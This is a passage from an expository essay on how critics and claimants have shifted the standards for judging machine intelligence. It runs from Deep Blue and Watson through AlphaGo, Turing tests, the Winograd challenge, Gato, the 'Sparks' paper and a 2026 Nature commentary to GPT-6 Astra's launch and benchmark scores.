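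Hofstadter, who helped make famous the complaint that critics move the standard, comes closest to having done so himself. In 1979 he predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, and that such a program might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised that it didn't.

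He had good reason to change his mind. He had predicted that only a general program could win at chess, but a program that could do nothing else was winning, so he had learned that chess was a poor proxy. But he also said that music and writing, unlike chess, require a soul, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level. That sounds more like protecting human status. In a 2023 interview about language models, however, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this showed he had been naive.

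Kasparov changed his position more often. In January 1988, according to Scientific American (1990), he said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, but one did ten months later. In 1989, Hoekenga reports, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he thought impossible. After the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, in which the computer offered a pawn, he wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he had glimpsed artificial intelligence for the first time. By 2010 he wrote that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. He was entitled to drop the link he had asserted in 1989, because Deep Blue could not write plays and so had shown it to be false. Wounded pride is also an obvious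 explanation for the change, since he had lost to Deep Blue in the meantime.

### McCarthy's objection to Deep Blue

McCarthy complained about the AI effect, but according to Wikipedia he did not consider Deep Blue a good example of it. He gave his reasons in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy 1997), a book review published a month after the match. He thought chess should serve AI as the fruit fly serves genetics, as a simple case for studying general mechanisms. Programmers had instead acted like geneticists who spend decades breeding fruit flies to race, which would produce some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

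He named three things that human players do and that programmers had given up in favour of speed. People ignore most moves without examining them (he added in a note that Deep Blue apparently did a little of this). They recognise that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one, whereas programs rejected the same move millions of times. They also divide the board into regions, study each, and consider how they interact. To show why this last ability matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as before but a program like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply.

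McCarthy was wrong to expect that master-level chess would require something like these abilities. But he had said what he wanted from chess long before a program won, so the dates suggest that this list was not just a reaction to losing. In *John McCarthy and computer chess*, an online post about a dinner conversation, mclure (1981) reports that McCarthy was already unhappy that programs contained less and less AI and relied on brute force. In a draft from May 1989, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business.

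Drew McDermott, who had mocked wishful names in AI research in the 1970s, argues in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that the machine is unintelligent because it is narrow. It can win a game but cannot recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or discuss the game it has just won. He rejects the popular argument that it is unintelligent because it searches "blindly". Any truly intelligent computer will consist of steps that look just as blind, he writes, and so presumably does the brain. He also admits telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

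McDermott's distinction between objecting to blind search and objecting to narrowness is especially useful. The first objection would exclude every possible machine, so critics who make it can be accused of ignoring evidence. The second excludes Deep Blue, but a later builder could meet it by making a program with a wider range of abilities. McCarthy's complaint about method fits with the second objection if a program's method is evidence of what else it can do. A program that wins by dividing up problems might be able to do other things, while one that wins by checking billions of chess positions almost certainly can't.

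Some of the press reaction had little to do with either argument. A columnist in Westword, a Denver weekly, called Deep Blue a glorified washer-dryer. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* granted that no human could beat the champion without significant intelligence, then said Deep Blue had no more mind than a flowerpot. The wish to protect human status probably explains much of the tone, but it doesn't show that the writers had changed their standard, because nobody has produced earlier articles in which they said such a win would impress them. An essay in the Washington Examiner, by contrast, marvelled that machines "are not supposed to play this way".

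Other critics never accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence. Gonçalves writes that before 1949 Turing was content to use it as a first test. That year the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because it is bound by rules, and demanded mastery of language. Turing's game of typed conversation was in part a concession to them. So a claimant made at least one important move away from chess, at his critics' request, almost half a century before a machine won.

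### Watson and medicine

IBM's next famous contest was *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz whose clues are full of puns and allusions. In February 2011, the company's Watson system finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the show's history.

Watson analysed the wording of a clue, searched a large store of text for possible answers, and used many separate programs to score how well each one fitted. It combined the scores into a level of confidence and buzzed only if it was high enough. In the final round of the first game, it had to answer regardless of its confidence. The category was US cities, and Watson answered Toronto, a mistake that a person who knew enough to beat Jennings would not have made.

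The contest also tested buzzer speed. Watson received each clue as text and could press the buzzer with almost perfect timing, while Jennings and Rutter often knew an answer but were too slow. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) discusses this sort of unfairness in contests between people and machines.

Critics who had said in advance that winning a quiz would show general intelligence are hard to find, so there was little standard to move. The philosopher John Searle wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that Watson did not know it had won, but he had been saying since 1980 that no program understands anything merely by running. IBM, which had chosen the quiz, drew the larger conclusion from the win. Within days it announced a plan to apply Watson to medicine, and it later advertised the system as an aid in treating cancer.

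Watson's results in medicine were poor. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson-based treatment adviser that it never used on patients, according to a University of Texas audit. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and gave no opinion on whether the system worked. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson, which doctors in New York had trained partly on invented patients. Watson did better at a hospital in Bangalore, where its advice matched the specialists' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, though agreement doesn't show that patients benefited. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

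Medicine was a fair test of whether Watson's success at the quiz would carry over to other work, because IBM had proposed it. A quiz clue has one short answer, which is usually somewhere in the text that Watson searched. A patient's record is long, incomplete and full of abbreviations, and often no document says what the best treatment is. People who were impressed in 2011 and less so by 2018 had learned from IBM's own work in medicine that the quiz was a poor proxy for broader ability.

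### What "general" meant for AlphaGo and AlphaZero

After Deep Blue, researchers turned to the board game Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls it the "new grand test of intelligence". A Go position can offer up to 361 moves, too many for Deep Blue's method, and nobody knew how to write a good function for scoring positions. In July 1997, weeks after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in *The New York Times* that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing".

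In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Plaat reports that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest plausible moves and another to estimate who was winning, and explored only the promising lines. It had learned first from millions of positions in human games and then by playing against itself. The next month Johnson wrote about the match again, under a headline that said the program had needed "a human army".

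This looks like a clear case of critics moving the standard. Their new objection lasted only until 2017, when DeepMind built a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games and beat the earlier one by 100 games to 0. But playing Go was no better evidence of real intelligence than playing chess, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

McCarthy's review allows a more precise test because he specified what a Go program would need. He said it would have to ignore most moves, and AlphaGo did. He also thought dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary", but AlphaGo had no separate procedure for that. Its networks may have learned something equivalent, though nobody designed them to. So a task can require fewer abilities than a critic expected, even when the critic named them in advance and had good reasons.

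In the title of DeepMind's 2018 paper on the successor, AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, the word "general" describes the algorithm. AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a network that played at random. It played against itself, using search to find better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the winner. After nine hours of this training on thousands of specialised chips, it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, by 155 wins to 6 in a thousand games, with the rest drawn. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of the number Deep Blue examined.

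The same procedure worked for all three games, which was a real advance on Deep Blue. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one trained on chess could not play Go, so each trained system was still too narrow to support a claim that general intelligence had arrived. In all three games, two players take turns, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part, and the rules determine exactly who has won. Most problems outside games lack nearly all of these features. The paper fairly claimed only a step towards a system that could learn to master any game.

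Even within Go, the programs' skill had odd gaps. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a program built on AlphaZero's methods and stronger than any human, in 14 of 15 games. While drawing its play to other parts of the board, he slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, a danger that a human professional would have noticed. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for weaknesses.

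### Eugene Goostman and GPT-4.5

In June 2014, the University of Reading ran a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations, and ten of them (33%) mistook a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. The university announced that a computer had passed the test for the first time.

The 30% pass mark came from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, and the game itself requires more. Goostman also presented itself as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in his second language, so judges could excuse any strange or ignorant answer. Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude machines built specially to pass. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a structure decided in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Critics who dismissed Goostman were therefore keeping to Turing's standard, which the organisers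 had lowered.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better test, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their participants, 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, played 1,023 rounds. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Someone guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

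| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four, so it easily met Turing's stricter condition. The low score for ELIZA, which mostly turns a user's statements into questions, suggests that the interrogators would not mistake just any chatbot for a person. GPT-4.5 needed written instructions to act like a shy young person who used slang, and without them it did about as well as Goostman had. But the game requires playing a part, as the man does in Turing's original version. GPT-4.5 also generated its own replies, whereas Goostman's makers had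 largely written its replies in advance.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says the 2025 Turing test result "barely made the news". Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before machines mastered language, that learning and using it require no intelligence. The question is fair, and anyone who had treated the test as decisive but was unmoved by the result should answer it.

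But many experts had given up on the test long before. In 1995 Marvin Minsky urged Hugh Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize", which was awarded at an annual chatbot contest, and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "Turing Test Considered Harmful". No machine was close to passing then, so they were not escaping an unwelcome result. ELIZA had already shown in the 1960s that people will attribute understanding to a very simple program. The third explanation fits these critics, who had never agreed to accept a pass or had withdrawn their agreement decades earlier.

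Critics could rule out Deep Blue as generally intelligent because it could only play chess. They can't make the same objection to GPT-4.5, though they may have others. Turing's game was supposed to show whether a machine could deal with any subject. The interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk, so the experiment is weak evidence of range, but GPT-4.5 could also write a sonnet, explain a joke and say what checkmate is.

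### A test that its own makers gave up

The clearest case of the same people changing their assessment involves sentences with an ambiguous "they", which Terry Winograd had made famous. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis (who had reviewed Hofstadter's book) and Leora Morgenstern proposed a set of such sentences as a replacement for the Turing test. They wrote that anything that answered correctly was very probably doing what people would call thinking in a human. They also expected that access to a lot of English text might not help much.

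By 2019, language models trained on large amounts of English text were scoring about 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with three colleagues, concedes that machines had beaten the test but denies that they had acquired human common sense.

Davis and Morgenstern did move the standard, in the plain meaning of the phrase. They said so in the title of a paper and explained that the sentences could be solved using patterns in text that they had expected to be of little use. Their denial also had support, since the models of 2019 still made elementary mistakes about everyday situations. Critics can hardly respond better than this after losing. Still, someone who has been wrong about what one test requires should be less confident about the next, and critics rarely say that they are.

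Julian Togelius, one of Canaan's co-authors and a researcher on AI in games, doesn't think it matters that critics moved the standard. In *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (2020) he argues that each success teaches people something about the task, such as whether it needed intelligence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) instead describes this process as an important limitation of AI research, because building machines keeps changing the idea of intelligence that researchers set out to study. Togelius is right about chess and Go, but his argument works less well as a general defence, because it would also excuse a critic who moved the standard for no reason.

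### When claimants lower the standard

Claimants have also changed the standards, usually by lowering them. The clearest example is the 30% threshold used to claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, went each year to the most convincing program, although none had passed the test. PC Therapist won the first three contests.

A subtler way to lower a standard is to shrink the task until the machine can do it. In *Why the Deep Blues?* the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that whenever people imagine a computer to be intelligent, they are disregarding whatever it cannot perceive. That is not always true, but it was in 1997. A member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, watched the board, typed in Kasparov's moves and moved Deep Blue's pieces. Everyone agreed to call choosing the moves "playing chess". That was reasonable for a chess match,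 but much less so for what *Newsweek* advertised as "the brain's last stand".

Togelius's history is mostly a parody of claimants. He imagines an enthusiast responding to each breakthrough, from the Logic Theorist to GPT-3, by explaining why the task required real intelligence. The enthusiast says that AlphaZero, which could learn chess as well as Go, could be taught "basically anything". Critics who later discounted these tasks were often correcting an inference that claimants should not have drawn.

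Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after every advance to keep them apart, but that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it. OpenAI's charter has included a demanding definition of AGI since 2018: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought the company had achieved AGI, he did not say that Astra met this definition.

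## The view that language models are already general

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a neural network that played Atari games, captioned photographs, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind had trained it on 604 tasks, and it used the same weights for all of them. This range made it harder for critics to dismiss as narrow than Deep Blue or the AlphaZero network that played chess, each of which could do only one thing.

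DeepMind trained Gato to perform every task by predicting what came next in a sequence of numbers. The numbers represented words, patches of images, button presses and the movements of robot joints. The network predicted pieces of words in a conversation, for example, and button presses in a game. For games and robots, it learned from recordings of other programs, most of which were built for a single task.

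Gato's results were broad but mediocre. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, it scored at least halfway between a random player and the specialist. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. Its makers reported that its conversation was often superficial or factually wrong.

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had worked on Gato, replied on Twitter to an article that called the system mediocre: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He listed what was still missing, including bigger and safer models, better memory and more kinds of data, and wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI. He claimed that the method was sufficient, but didn't say that Gato itself was general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, answered that larger models had kept making the same kinds of mistake, and that nobody could assume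 more scale would fix them.

Gato's makers also tested it on four tasks they had left out of its training. They wanted it to learn each task from a few examples in its input, but it could not process a long enough sequence, so they trained it further on each task instead. The earlier training usually helped, but on a boxing game a network without it learned better. Gato could therefore do mostly the tasks its makers had chosen to train it on.

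### Why predicting words might give breadth

Language models looked more promising because ordinary text contains a huge number of tasks. Continuing "The capital of Chad is" requires knowing some geography, and continuing "17 × 24 =" requires arithmetic. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a harder example in 2023. When the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page of a novel, he said, a model would have to solve the crime to predict the next word well.

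Blaise Agüera y Arcas has called language an "AGI-complete" task. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be turned into it, so a method that solves it can solve them all. The idea behind his remark is that almost any question with a written answer can be turned into a prediction problem by writing the question down and predicting what comes next.

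It is less obvious that training will produce a model that answers the hard questions correctly. Training lowers the model's average surprise, which is −log₂ *p* bits for a word to which it gave probability *p*. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 words and the model's surprise averages 3 bits per word, for a total of 300,000 bits. If the model considers eight suspects equally likely, the murderer's name adds −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Solving the crime would remove only those 3 bits, a hundred-thousandth of the total, while predicting commas slightly better could lower the total by far more.

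This arithmetic supports both sides. A model can predict very well on average and still miss most of the murderers, so good prediction doesn't guarantee good reasoning. But once a model has learned the grammar and the common facts, it can improve further only on the difficult predictions, which may be why larger models kept acquiring abilities that smaller ones lacked. Companies also now train their models further on problems where only a correct answer earns a reward, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits this training alongside the original kind. The success of current models therefore only partly supports the claim that predicting words is enough.

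Agüera y Arcas later went further in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). According to a summary by MIT's Poggio Lab, the book argues that intelligence is prediction, whether by an organism or a machine, and that language models are really intelligent. Accepting that definition settles most of the question of whether a model is intelligent before anyone examines the model.

### The "already here" essay

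In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals of that year had many flaws, but that people would look back on them as the first true examples of AGI.

They listed five ways in which the models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they could handle (images and sound as well as text), the languages they knew, and their "instructability". The last matters most for generality, because a user can describe a new task in the prompt and the model will attempt it without further training. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which it defines as opposites with the same number of letters ("love" and "hate" would qualify). A model that answers correctly has followed a definition it had probably never seen.

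Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used this ability to separate general systems from narrow ones. They argued that training a system on many tasks did not make it general, because it could still do only the tasks its engineers had thought of. By that standard, Gato was narrow, or nearly so, despite being trained on 604 tasks. They held that a language model could competently do "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided the task could be posed and answered in words and its results could be measured.

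Other passages in the essay don't fit this claim well. The essay admits that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. It also says that passing a law or medical exam did not qualify a model to be a lawyer or doctor, partly because developers often tuned models to that type of exam. But giving legal advice is an information task, so either "competently" means something well below professional standard, or the claim was false in 2023. DeepMind's scheme, which graded the models of the time as only "Emerging AGI", suggests the first reading.

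"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compared the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although modern ones are vastly better. The comparison is helpful up to a point. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but with enough time and storage it could in principle have carried out any calculation that a modern computer can. Nobody has a similar argument for the 2023 models, and their successors do things that they could not have done at any speed.

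Much of the essay explains why others would disagree, giving four reasons: distrust of the tests, commitment to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. Some critics surely had such motives, but that doesn't make them wrong. The essay is more persuasive when it divides criticisms into prescriptive and empirical ones. A prescriptive critic holds that a system must be built in a certain way, for instance with explicit symbols, to count as intelligent. An empirical critic predicts that a system built the wrong way will fail. The essay rejects prescriptive criticism and welcomes empirical criticism, which a machine can refute by passing a well-made test. McDermott had made much the same distinction about Deep Blue.

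The essay drew harsh criticism. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed it in a long line of premature announcements. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode to it, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), and called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". The charge of moving goalposts had some basis, since many people had understood AGI to mean something at least as capable as a person. But Ben Goertzel's book on AGI had not required that, so the lower standard seems to predate the essay.

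### Microsoft's "sparks"

The essay appeared seven months after a more cautious paper with far more evidence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), in which DeepMind presented its grading scheme, distinguishes the two positions, noting that some experts saw "sparks" of AGI in the latest models and some went as far as to assert that the models were AGI.

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it, which differed from the version released to the public.

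"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. For AGI, the paper added the requirement that these abilities be at or above the human level.

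They chose not to rely on standard benchmarks, because GPT-4 might have seen the questions during training. They made up unusual tasks instead and followed up on the answers, more like psychologists interviewing a subject than engineers measuring a product. Three of their experiments give the flavour:

- They asked for a picture of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. GPT-4 had no way to see a picture, but its code produced a crude, recognisable unicorn built from simple shapes. The researchers then deleted the part of the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It put it on the head.
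- They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would be stable. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, resting the laptop on the eggs, and putting the bottle and finally the nail on top.
- They adapted a test that psychologists use to find out whether young children understand false beliefs. Alice puts a photo in one shared computer folder, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the first folder.

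The unicorn drawing is the strongest of these examples. Few people can have written TikZ code for unicorns, and GPT-4 could restore a horn that had been deleted from the code, which shows that it could work out which lines drew the head. The stacking answer is sensible, but nobody tested it by stacking the objects.

The paper also reports failures at some length. When the researchers typed "7 * 4 + 8 * 8 =", GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92. On problems of this form with single-digit numbers, it was right only 58% of the time. When they told it to write out the intermediate steps, it was right every time with numbers up to 40. They also asked for a short poem whose last sentence repeated the first with the words in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with a good sentence and ended with gibberish, because it had not chosen an opening that would make sense backwards.

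Bubeck and his colleagues traced both failures to the way a language model writes. It produces one word at a time and cannot go back, so it does badly when the beginning of an answer depends on the end. Writing out the steps helps with arithmetic, because the model can use each step to work out the next, but it doesn't help with the poem.

These failures explain the word "sparks". The researchers called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, and denied that it came close to doing everything a person can do. It had no long-term memory and, once trained, could learn from experience only within a single conversation. It was also bad at separating reliable answers from guesses. These are serious shortcomings under the 1994 definition, which includes learning from experience. But the researchers argued that GPT-4 did well in so many unrelated areas, and so much better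 than earlier models, that "narrow" no longer described it.

### Access, repeatability and overlap

Marcus complained that outsiders could not check any of this because they did not have the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had tested and did not know what was in its training data. He thought this made the paper closer to a press release than to science. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University made a similar criticism to *The New York Times*, and pointed out that Bubeck and his colleagues had called their own approach subjective and informal.

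The complaint about repeatability was correct, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 while the researchers were testing it. Bubeck later said that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI trained the model to be safer. Someone who tried the prompt on the public version and got a worse unicorn could not tell whether the paper had exaggerated or the model had changed. The researchers did print their prompts and GPT-4's answers, so anybody could try the same prompts on the public version. But they also chose which conversations to print, and a reader cannot tell how many less impressive ones they left out.

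The objection about training data was the most damaging, because a model that has seen a problem and its solution can answer without reasoning. The engineer Horace He tested the public version of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. Inventing new stories, as Microsoft had done with Alice and Bob, only partly answers the objection, because the story uses new details, such as the folders, but keeps the plot of a test that psychologists have published many times.

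Microsoft's researchers had a better answer elsewhere in the paper. They collected 100 problems that LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, had posted after GPT-4's training data ended:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 68.2% | 40.0% | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| LeetCode's human users | 72.2% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 38.2% |

GPT-4 did about as well as LeetCode's users on interview problems it could not have memorised. This result and its weaker one on contest problems can both be right, because interview questions resemble one another more than contest problems do, so a model can solve more of them with familiar methods. Together, the results suggest that the GPT-4 of 2023 could handle new problems that weren't too different from familiar ones.

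### The 2026 commentary in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Their fields run from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning. They made the claim without Microsoft's reservations. As Chen put it to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

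They start from a common informal definition of a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think people wrongly add the requirements that it be perfect, master every subject, work the way a brain does, and surpass humans. No individual person meets the first two requirements.

Johnson sorted the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first, roughly the level of the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an international olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and his colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

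Most of the commentary answers objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a blog for philosophers, quotes several of the answers:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models confidently state falsehoods | So do people, who have false memories and biases |
| They have no model of the world | That takes only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
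| They have no body | Nobody would deny intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his |
| They set no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of correct answers that speaks only when asked, would still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

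The argument about bodies answers anyone who thinks intelligence requires one, but it fits less well with the commentary's own definition. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, then the alien on the radio is intelligent but isn't an AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, makes a related objection, that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same.

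The chess master is also a weaker example than it seems. The time he took to learn is irrelevant to how well he plays, but it does matter to whether he could soon learn something new, and generality includes tasks that nobody prepared the system for. In the commentary's favor, a model can learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, however much text it needed beforehand.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could hold a conversation without any intelligence. No such table could exist in practice, because a message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, could take about 10¹⁴³ forms, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this but thinks it is beside the point, because the example shows that the right outputs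 don't guarantee intelligence and leaves open how small an unintelligent system could be. He is right that there is no guarantee, but Chen and his colleagues claimed only that evidence accumulates, and behaviour that no buildable look-up table could produce is some evidence.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that intelligence is the best explanation of what people do because nobody fully knows how human minds work. Language models, on this view, are different because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that known mechanism already explains what they do. This comes very close to the AI effect in its strongest form. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained how minds work. Vannacci also overstates what is known, since Bergen told Johnson that researchers do not understand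 why they succeeded.

The other main reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, disputed the evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in it that high scores on known tests are not the same as the flexibility that AGI used to mean. In one of their examples, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the prompt flagged the uncertainty. That is a real difference in performance, which a good test could measure. *Rumors* also played down the models' mathematics as mostly recombining existing techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. Later results in 2026 have made that claim much harder to defend.

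Some critics would not accept any amount of behavioural evidence. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser replies that one must first establish what intelligence is and how anyone could know that a machine has it, and that the commentary assumes the answers to both questions. But if generality means the range of tasks a system can handle, a machine could be general whatever intelligence is.

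### GPT-6 Astra

Scholars and researchers had already claimed that AGI had arrived. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of the company selling the system was making the claim too. Greg Brockman said at a press briefing that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. According to the report that Siegler quotes, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

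Brockman would not officially declare that AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him leaving it "up to the reader to decide for themselves if this qualifies for them". He noted that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, then called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His statement "I think we're there" is still a factual claim that can be wrong, even though no test could show that a spiritual concept is absent.

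The launch page makes no such statement. There, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and otherwise relies on its scores. Reporters had to supply their own definitions of AGI, and these differed. Constantin wrote that OpenAI uses the term to mean systems generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the more demanding definition in the company's charter.

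Jensen Huang of Nvidia endorsed the claim on 6 September. His post, which Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) reproduces, mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors that trained Astra and the 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) points out that he had already announced AGI in March, based on a popular program for running AI agents. On a recent earnings call he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had arrived for certain tasks, though a system limited to certain tasks is narrow, however good it is at them.

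The most interesting evidence for Astra's range is that it can operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Franzen reports that Brockman told reporters progress had been held up because people had to "very painstakingly" write connections between AI models and each piece of software. The General Problem Solver needed a programmer to describe each new puzzle, and Cyc needed a new interface for a hospital. A system that can use any program a person can use would not need that preparation. In a demonstration, Astra formatted a contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court.

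OpenAI published scores on several dozen tests, of which these are a small selection:

| Test | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using desktop software | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
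| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business tasks | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several tests combined | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra is clearly an extraordinary system. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. But the table is an odd basis for announcing a new era. Astra barely beats its predecessor on the combined index and loses to Claude Fable 5.1, so if Astra is an AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 has a fair claim to be one too, and Brockman did not say so. He relied more on Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which depended on the harness.

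The old worry about overlap with training data came up again in the cybersecurity tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the training data, OpenAI built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, while Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5%. The new set may be harder, so the lower scores don't prove that either model had memorised answers. Still, Astra's score on the new set was about seven times Sol's, which is better evidence of an advance than its perfect score on the original.

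### What the case depends on

Put together, the argument from the 2023 essay to Astra runs roughly like this:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do most of the intellectual tasks that an ordinary person can do, about as well as that person.
2. What a system does on suitable tests is good evidence of what it can do elsewhere.
3. The best language models do well on such tests across most intellectual tasks.
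4. The tasks they fail at are not ones that a general intelligence has to manage.

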